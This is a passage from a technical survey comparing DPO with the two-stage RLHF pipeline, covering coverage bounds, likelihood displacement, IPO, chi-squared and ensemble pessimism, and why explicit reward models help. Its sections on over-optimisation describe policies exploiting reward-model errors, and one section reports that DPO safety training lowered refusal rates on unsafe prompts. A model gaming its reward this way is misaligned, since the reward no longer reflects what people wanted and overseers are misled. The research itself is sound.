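Capping the reward helps little if the cap is high relative to $\beta$. If the reward model scores the invented death one point above the polite email, the optimal policy gives the invented death a probability of 55% at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. PPO with a small $\beta$ therefore needs a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses either nearly correctly or too low.

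Xu and colleagues also ran a small test in which the reference policy gave the uncompared responses some probability. They created eight prompts and eight possible responses, made one response the best for each prompt, and trained small neural networks on a random set of comparisons that left many pairs out. DPO raised some of the uncompared responses above their reference probabilities, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also scored some uncompared responses too highly, but PPO with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy. This test is a better guide to practice than the counter-example, but it used a single artificial dataset, and PPO's success depended on the penalty being strong enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

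### Global and partial coverage

The earlier counter-example assumed that people always prefer the same response, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and it allowed the learned reward to be arbitrarily wrong. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, sought a separation without these weaknesses by assuming that the true reward is bounded and that both methods learn it accurately on responses the reference policy typically generates.

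They then define two kinds of coverage, taking the responses in the data to come from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

One of those possible policies always writes the reference policy's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. In the email example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 5. There are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token replies, so some reply must have a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{470}$. A real language model satisfies the condition, but with a constant too large to be useful.

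Partial coverage places the same kind of limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only on policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. This requirement is weaker because it doesn't apply to policies far from the reference, such as one that always produces the rarest reply.

Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ be the average squared errors of the implicit and explicit rewards on the reference policy's responses. If every learned score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, Song and colleagues prove that

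$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big).$$

The second bound uses the smaller constant because bounded scores keep the policy near the reference policy. Both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ lie between $\exp(-R'/\beta)$ and $\exp(R'/\beta)$, so no response can become more than $\exp(2R'/\beta)$ times as probable as it is under the reference policy, and the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$.

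DPO has no such limit, and Song and colleagues show that without global coverage, a policy can have a small reward error and still score minus infinity on $J$. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are each 0.1 too low. At $\beta = 1$, those two responses have a total probability of only 90.5%, so the third must receive the other 9.5%. The KL penalty is then infinite because the reference policy gives that response zero probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same error would give the third response 63%.

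This proof also relies on a reference probability of zero, but the problem remains serious even when that probability is positive but tiny. If the third response had a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ and the policy assigned it a probability of 9.5%, the KL divergence would be about 100. No plausible reward would offset a penalty of that size at $\beta = 1$.

Song and colleagues concede that the pipeline would also fail in this example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. They don't assume a similar limit for DPO, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural ceiling. The separation between the two methods therefore comes from capping only one of the rewards.

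*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* restates the theorem but explains it differently, saying that online methods explore and so find good responses missing from the data. PPO can find such responses, but only the old reward model is available to score them. The proof by Song and colleagues doesn't assume that sampling adds information about what people prefer.

Partial coverage can also be a weak guarantee. Song and colleagues calculate that with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, a response with final probability $p$ can become up to $\exp(\varepsilon/p)$ times as likely as before, or about 3.6 billion times when $\varepsilon = 2.2$ and $p = 0.1$. They therefore have to assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the policy's probability, divided by the reference probability. In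 the form used there, a chi-squared divergence of 2.2 would limit the same response to a 54-fold increase.

### DPO with a penalty on new samples

If the missing penalty is the problem, a developer can add it to DPO without bringing back the reward model. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate and reduce its KL divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or scores. In the email example, the first policy would have a lower HyPO loss than the second, because their DPO losses are equal and the second has four times the KL divergence.

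Song and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and repeating each run three times:

| Model size | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

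HyPO won more often and stayed closer to the reference policy at both model sizes. It still had a lower KL when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one.

The results on general conversation were less clear. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods' averages differed by less than 0.2 points.

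HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not capture everything online training contributes, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because it has to generate text during training.

### What decides the remaining probabilities

The penalty narrows the range of possible probabilities for the email with the invented death, but neither the penalty nor a single comparison between two other emails determines the probability. Something else in training must determine it, and in a very simple model we can work out exactly what.

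Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each email. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each DPO step on the labelled pair raises the polite email's logit, lowers the curt email's by the same amount and doesn't change the logit of the email with the invented death. When the gap in implicit reward reaches 2.2, the probabilities are 78% for the polite email, 9% for the curt one and 13% for the one with the invented death. Now suppose an explicit reward model is also a table, with every score starting at zero. At the same point in its training, its scores are 1.1, −1.1 and 0, and PPO produces the same policy from them.

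Both methods assign the email with the invented death a value halfway between those of the other two emails. That value comes from the starting point of training, not from any labeller's opinion. If people actually consider the invented death one point worse than the curt email, its optimal probability is about 2%.

The result also depends on when training stops. If it continues until the gap reaches 10, the probability of the invented death falls to 0.3%. Different starting probabilities can reverse the direction of the change. If the reference policy had written the curt email 78% of the time and the polite one 2%, the same training to a gap of 2.2 would have raised the probability of the invented death from 20% to 38%, because the curt email would have lost so much probability.

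A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on a comparison between two emails also changes the probabilities of other emails. Raising the probability of one apology tends to raise the probability of similar ones. Song and colleagues study this with responses described by a few numerical features. Suppose three emails contain no apology, a brief apology and a full apology, and the reward rises linearly with the amount of apology. If people prefer the brief apology to none by a certain margin, a linear model predicts that they will prefer the full apology to the brief one by the same margin, even if nobody has compared those two, and that they will prefer ten apologies even more.

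The worked example in the paper contains an error, because it gives the unseen response the lowest reward but concludes that training should favour it. The argument holds with the rewards reversed, and the experiments support it. Song and colleagues created 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised the best response's probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. They then removed the shared features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about any other. This version had 500 responses with random rewards, and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the comparisons gave no evidence that those responses were good.

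Shared parameters are therefore useful when the pattern in the compared responses also holds for responses nobody compared. The training data cannot show whether it does. If politeness and length always increase together in that data, it also cannot show which of the two the network should extend to other responses.

A better loss function cannot supply the missing information either. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for any method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than $C/n$, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ measures how poorly the reference policy covers the optimal one. The hard cases occur when the reference policy rarely produces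 a response that the optimal policy produces often. If $C$ is 150, a method can need about 150 times as many comparisons to reach the same divergence as it would if $C$ were 1.

Kim and colleagues present this as a limit on offline learning, but it also applies to the standard two-stage pipeline, because people never label the additional responses that PPO samples. Labelling responses from the policy as it changes avoids this limit, since each round of training can improve the next round's coverage.

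### Prompts without comparisons

Unlike standard DPO, the pipeline can also train on prompts for which nobody compared responses. Suppose the labelled data is all about late assignments, and an unlabelled prompt asks for help declining a wedding invitation. If the reward model has learned that people like polite emails, it will probably score a polite refusal highly, and PPO will make such refusals more likely. The KL penalty also applies to this prompt, which limits how far the policy drifts there. DPO's loss has no term for this prompt. The policy's responses to it will still change, because the parameters are shared, but nothing in the loss measures or limits that change.

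The additional prompts only let the pipeline transfer to the policy what the reward model learned from the original comparisons. This helps or harms depending on whether the reward model's predictions about invitations are better or worse than the changes DPO would make by accident. More prompts will not correct a consistent error. For example, if the reward model overrates long refusals, each additional invitation gives PPO another opportunity to learn to write them.

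Developers can also use such prompts without reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues train an explicit reward model, use it to score a fixed set of responses in advance, and train the policy so that the gap between two implicit rewards matches the gap between the two explicit scores. The responses need no human labels, and the policy generates nothing during training. They prove that this method has the same optimum as the pipeline's second stage if the set of responses is sufficiently diverse. In the email example, a developer could add a pair that includes the email with the invented death. If the reward model scored that email halfway between the other two, the policy would learn to write it 13% of the time. The score would still be a guess, but the developer could inspect and correct it before training the policy.

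## Falling probability of preferred answers and over-optimisation

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the polite and curt emails a log-probability of −10 each, and training lowers the polite one to −12 and the curt one to −20. The gap between them grows from 0 to 8, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.37. The polite email is now about 3,000 times as likely as the curt one, but about 7 times less likely than before training.

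In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

The two emails each started with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so lowering these alone moves less than 0.01% of the policy's total probability to other responses. The larger risk is that the same update also makes many similar polite emails less likely, because their probabilities depend on the same parameters. Whether this does any harm depends on which responses become more likely.

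Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Even the optimal policy often displaces a chosen response. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a labeller who saw only the curt email and the one with the invented death would usually choose the curt one. The optimal policy still cuts the curt email's probability from 30% to 17% because the polite email is better than both, so a method that always raised the probability of the chosen response would get this case wrong.

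To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the model had already been through a round of SFT on the preferred words. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

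### Why similar answers are the risk

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. It also stores a list of the same length for each token, called the token's unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never".

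Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for emphasis:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 90% | 25% |
| Never | (3, 1) | −4 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 75% |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), the direction of less disagreement and less emphasis. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction lowers the score of "Never" more than that of "No", as the loss requires, but it raises the score of "Yes". The subtraction cancels what the two answers have in common, so training acts only on their differences, and "Yes" happens to lie in that direction.

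Razin and colleagues prove that two things push the chosen token's probability down: similarity between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and other likely tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. In the table, the unembeddings stay fixed. Real training also changes them, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so similarity makes displacement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a policy has a separate logit for every response, each DPO step on a single pair raises the chosen response's probability.

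Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every token. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. For all the models tested, the log-probability of chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The difference in wording between the two responses did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

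*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one preference pair also changes the probability of related responses in other pairs, and suggests that this interference may cause some of the displacement.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result in Razin and colleagues' paper comes from ordinary safety training. They took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. They trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

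Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training was not meant to reduce refusals, since every pair with one refusal and one harmful answer favoured the refusal. But for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In these pairs, which resemble "No" against "Never", DPO made one refusal less likely relative to the other, and probability shifted to compliant answers.

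Razin and colleagues then adjusted the CHES score for length, because longer rejected responses tend to raise it, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did.

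Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, so part of the benefit may come simply from removing pairs of the same type. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, reduced refusals in both models. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved results on many benchmarks. In refusal training, refusals and harmful answers are opposites, so a shift from one to the other is easy to detect and dangerous.

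### Labels that all agree

Displacement lowers the chosen response's own probability. Training can also make the reward gap between the two responses too large, because the labels may put no limit on it. If every labeller prefers the polite email, the Bradley-Terry model can match the labels exactly only by giving that choice a probability of 1, which no finite reward gap does. A gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so a wider gap always fits slightly better.

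Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the strength of the KL penalty makes no difference when the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy depends on the gap divided by $\beta$, which stays infinite however large $\beta$ is, so the optimal policy never writes the curt email.

This can happen even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of people prefer the polite email, the correct gap is only 1.4. But three labels on the pair will all favour the polite email about half the time, and most datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the likely result as an under-regularised policy that may end up always giving the same response.

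The explicit reward model's loss does not limit the gap either, but Azar and colleagues argue that the pipeline holds up better because developers usually regularise the reward model. This keeps its gaps finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. On this account, DPO loses the protection of an underfitted reward model, though stopping DPO early can replace some of it.

A more direct solution changes what training rewards. Azar and colleagues show that the standard objective in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison. Moving from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning raises the log-odds by 0.4, while moving from 99% to 99.9% raises them by 2.3, even though the second change hardly matters to users. IPO, the method with the squared loss, maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a labelled pair, its loss is

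$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. Training widens the gap until the odds of the polite email against the curt one have risen about 148-fold, and narrows the gap if it overshoots. If 90 of 100 labels favour the polite email, 90 set the target at 5 and 10 set it at −5, so the gap settles at their average, 4. A larger $\beta$ lowers the target, which keeps the policy closer to the reference even when all the labels agree.

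*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO has a fixed target, an implicit reward gap of 0.5 for every pair, so it pushes too hard where one response is only slightly better and too little where the difference is large. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that IPO can also leave the dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one. For example, if the reference policy generates the curt email 20 times as often as the polite one and $\beta = 1$, a policy with zero IPO loss still generates the curt one about 12 times as often.

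IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. In the opening example, a policy that gives the polite email a log-probability of −12 and the curt one −17 has a gap of 5 and therefore no IPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$, although the polite email is 7 times less likely than at the start. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference policy. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution, but their proof requires comparisons that cover every response the reference policy can produce. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO in their one-word experiments.

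### How more training makes the policy worse

A policy can also get worse because training succeeds too well at the wrong objective. Take the reference policy that writes the polite email 40% of the time, the curt one 40% and the invented death 20%. Suppose their true rewards are 2.2, 0 and −1, but the reward model, which never saw the invented death in a comparison, scores it at 2.6. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these averages:

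| $\beta$ | KL from the reference policy | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 2.59 | −0.89 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises at first, mainly because the policy writes the curt email less often, and then falls as the policy increasingly writes the email that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimisation. It is also called reward exploitation when the policy exploits an error in an explicit reward model.

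Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in the two-stage pipeline. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model to label comparisons, then trained a proxy reward model on those labels. They optimised against the proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked the gold score. The curve of gold score against optimisation had a different mathematical form for each method, and its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Because the gold model was itself a network, the curves don't show how far either model was from real human judgement.

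DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across KL budgets, which limit how far the model can move from the reference policy. IPO also over-optimised, which suggests that unlimited reward gaps are only part of the cause, since a finite gap does not constrain responses that nobody compared.

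*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* found that DPO's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts peaked about halfway through the first pass over the data and then fell. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for longer. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not solve this, because the model wrote its best responses at a different point.

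### Pessimism about rare responses

Offline methods cannot determine whether an uncompared response is good, but they can avoid favouring it without evidence. Pessimistic methods score a response lower the less evidence the data provide about it, so training moves much probability to a response only when the data strongly support it.

An example from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows what this achieves. The reference policy produces a decent response 50% of the time, a useless one 49%, and two rare responses 0.5% each. The decent response has a reward of 0.5 and the useless one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which is which. In a dataset of 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner may then guess wrong.

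After a wrong guess, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ writes the bad rare response 60% of the time and the decent one 40%. Its average true reward is 0.20, lower than the untrained policy's 0.26. PPO would reach the same policy from the same rewards. Every response in the data has also become less likely, so the wrong guess causes both over-optimisation and displacement. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases the decent response's share to 83%, but raising it much further leaves the policy close to where it started.

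Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the method proposed in the paper, makes such bets expensive by changing one line of DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$, while χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

For a response that becomes 100 times as likely, $\log z$ is 4.6 but $z + \log z$ is 104.6, so large increases require far more reward. If rewards range from 0 to 2.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty allows a response to become up to 3.6 billion times as likely, while χPO limits the increase to roughly 23-fold, up to a constant factor. In the example with four responses, with the same wrong guess and $\beta = 0.1$, χPO produces the decent response 93% of the time and the bad rare one 3%, for an average reward of 0.47.

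The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty alone could set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the step that turns a policy into an implicit reward. Keeping the KL penalty prevents this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines the conditions under which other penalties keep DPO computable and stable.

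χPO comes with a guarantee. Let $C$ be the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses of some policy $\pi$ that one would like to match. After $n$ comparisons, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. Only the coverage of that one policy matters, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it could express. In the example, $C$ is 2 for always writing the decent response and 200 for always writing the good rare one, so the guarantee is useful for the first and nearly empty for the second.

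The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reference policy wrote the responses in the data.
- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards in a limited range. The bound grows exponentially with the width of that range.
- The network can express the best policy under the combined penalty, and its implicit rewards are bounded.
- The developer sets $\beta$ using $C$, which is unknown in practice. Without it, $C$ replaces $\sqrt{C}$ in the bound.

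The paper also proves a guarantee for an explicit reward model combined with a chi-squared penalty, so developers can use the same remedy in the two-stage pipeline. Adding an SFT term to DPO has a similar purpose, but the paper shows that this fails in general unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that real language models don't satisfy.

The tests used a 1-billion-parameter model and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o judging each summary against a baseline:

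| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. Bad settings hurt χPO much less than DPO, although four passes at $\beta = 0.05$ hurt it too. A developer who had already tuned DPO well would gain little from switching to χPO on this task.

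### When another model wrote the data

χPO's first assumption often fails. Several language models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and a developer training a smaller model cannot look up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave them. A response that is rare under the reference policy may be common in the data, and the reverse, so the ratio in χPO no longer measures how much evidence there is.

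Barla and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement between policies. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

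Suppose one policy writes the polite email 50% of the time, the curt one 5% and the one with the invented death 45%, while another policy writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Without the correction, taking the lower probability for each email gives 50%, 5% and 10%, which rescale to 77%, 8% and 15%. The polite email ends up with most of the probability because it was likely under both policies, whereas the invented death was likely under only one.

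Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible for a real model, but a program can sample from the same distribution exactly without doing so. It samples a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. Here it would accept 65% of samples, so it would need about 1.5 attempts per response. It needs more attempts when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation in their main tests, which combines the policies token by token.

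PEPO's guarantee also depends on the coverage of a single policy, and it requires no knowledge of who wrote the responses or of $C$. It assumes Bradley-Terry choices, bounded rewards and a tabular policy, with a separate entry for every response to every prompt. The number of comparisons required grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For 100-token replies, that square is about $10^{940}$, so the theorem explains why the method could work but doesn't give a useful estimate of how much data a language model needs. The tabular assumption also excludes a risk that real models have. All the add-ons start from the same model, so they may extrapolate to an unfamiliar response in the same wrong way, and the minimum would then offer no protection.

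In tests on UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling when it used enough add-ons, which meant two for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Using more made two of the models worse because each add-on learned from less data. With each method stopped at its best point, PEPO beat the starting Llama model on 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an SFT term. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

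PEPO also produces several policies that have to run together, rather than a single model that developers can train further, so it is suitable only as the last training step. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is to find a method whose guarantee holds for general policies, like χPO's, and which, like PEPO, doesn't require knowing which model wrote the data.

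## When a separate reward model learns more from the same data

A reward model trained on a set of comparisons contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons themselves. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. The responses that the policy samples in the second stage add no information about preferences either, because no person judges them. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite results from universities, companies and open-source developers in which online training with a reward model beat offline training. They ran experiments to find out what the extra stage contributes.

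### A controlled comparison

Comparing PPO with DPO changes the algorithm, the settings and the data at once. Swamy and colleagues removed as many of these differences as they could, using summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia language models. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model was the same network with one extra layer to produce a score. For the second stage they replaced PPO with online DPO, so both methods minimised the same loss with the same settings. As in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the reward model supplied the pairs, here from 25 new summaries of each post.

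GPT-4o clearly preferred the summaries from online DPO, although both methods took the same number of training steps and the proof that they have the same optimal policies predicts a tie. The reward model also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, more than a second pass of offline DPO did. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, online DPO's advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 points of win rate.

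### Explanations that fall short

One explanation is that responses from the current policy are inherently more useful for learning. Swamy and colleagues argue that sampling these responses adds no new human labels, and that with enough computation, the optimal policy could be found from the reward model without sampling. This rules out new information as the cause, but sampling could still make the optimal policy easier to find.

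They also tested whether redundant samples might help training, just as filling in extra squares of a sudoku makes it quicker to solve even if the original squares already determined the answer. Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the data for online DPO but barely changed the win rate.

The missing KL penalty on new responses is another possible explanation for the gap, and probably accounts for part of it. But the HyPO results suggested that restoring the penalty does not close the whole gap. Both methods also used the same form of regularisation in the controlled experiments.

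The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models may gain more from such variety than policies do. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. A reward model trained on it could still improve the offline DPO policy. But when training started from the SFT model, online DPO now only matched offline DPO. They expected this, because online DPO was just relabelling the same kind of summary, but it suggests that the source of the data affects at least part of the advantage.

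The last possible explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers from the same checkpoint: an explicit reward model, a policy that scores a response by its log-probability alone, and an ordinary DPO policy. On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, the explicit reward model was the most accurate and DPO the least. The ranking was the same when each scorer was used to pick the best summary from a large batch of new ones. Since the gap was already present on familiar data, better generalisation to unfamiliar data cannot be its root cause.

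### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a few checks might be enough to recognise a good reply to the professor, while writing one requires a suitable choice at every word.

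The argument also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to express both. It needs this assumption because two networks of the same size can express equally many reward models and policies. If the true reward is simple, the first stage can find it with relatively little data. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches through all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that restricting DPO to this smaller set would give the same policy as the pipeline, if the networks can express the relevant rewards and policies. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

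This is consistent with the exact one-to-one match between policies and implicit rewards, because the match is much easier to compute in one direction. Turning a policy into its implicit reward takes only a logarithm and a subtraction, whereas turning a reward into its optimal policy takes reinforcement learning. Fitting an implicit reward means learning the policy itself, so it is just as hard. On this account, the second stage supplies the computation needed to turn a simple reward into a complicated policy, but adds no information about preferences.

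The explanation makes predictions that Swamy and colleagues could test:

- If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch almost as well as models of the same size, and larger ones were no better.
- If writing becomes as easy as judging, the advantage should disappear. When the task was to write summaries of two words, online training improved the offline DPO policy by only about one point.
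- If judging becomes as hard as writing, the advantage should also disappear. They rewarded summaries for matching the words of a human-written summary in order, so a perfect judge would have to memorise every human summary, and could then simply copy them out. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

These results fit the explanation, but each experiment changes more than the relative difficulty. A two-word summary leaves any method little room for improvement. A reward model that has to memorise human summaries will also be inaccurate on new posts, and an inaccurate reward model would not help however hard summaries are to write. Other researchers dispute the explanation and attribute the difference to how closely the implicit reward depends on particular tokens.

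### Networks that cannot express the right answer

The networks in these experiments were nearly identical. Shi and colleagues ask what happens when the reward model or the policy is too limited. They assume unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation, so that any difference must come from what the networks can express. The result is four cases, scored by true reward minus the KL penalty:

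| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
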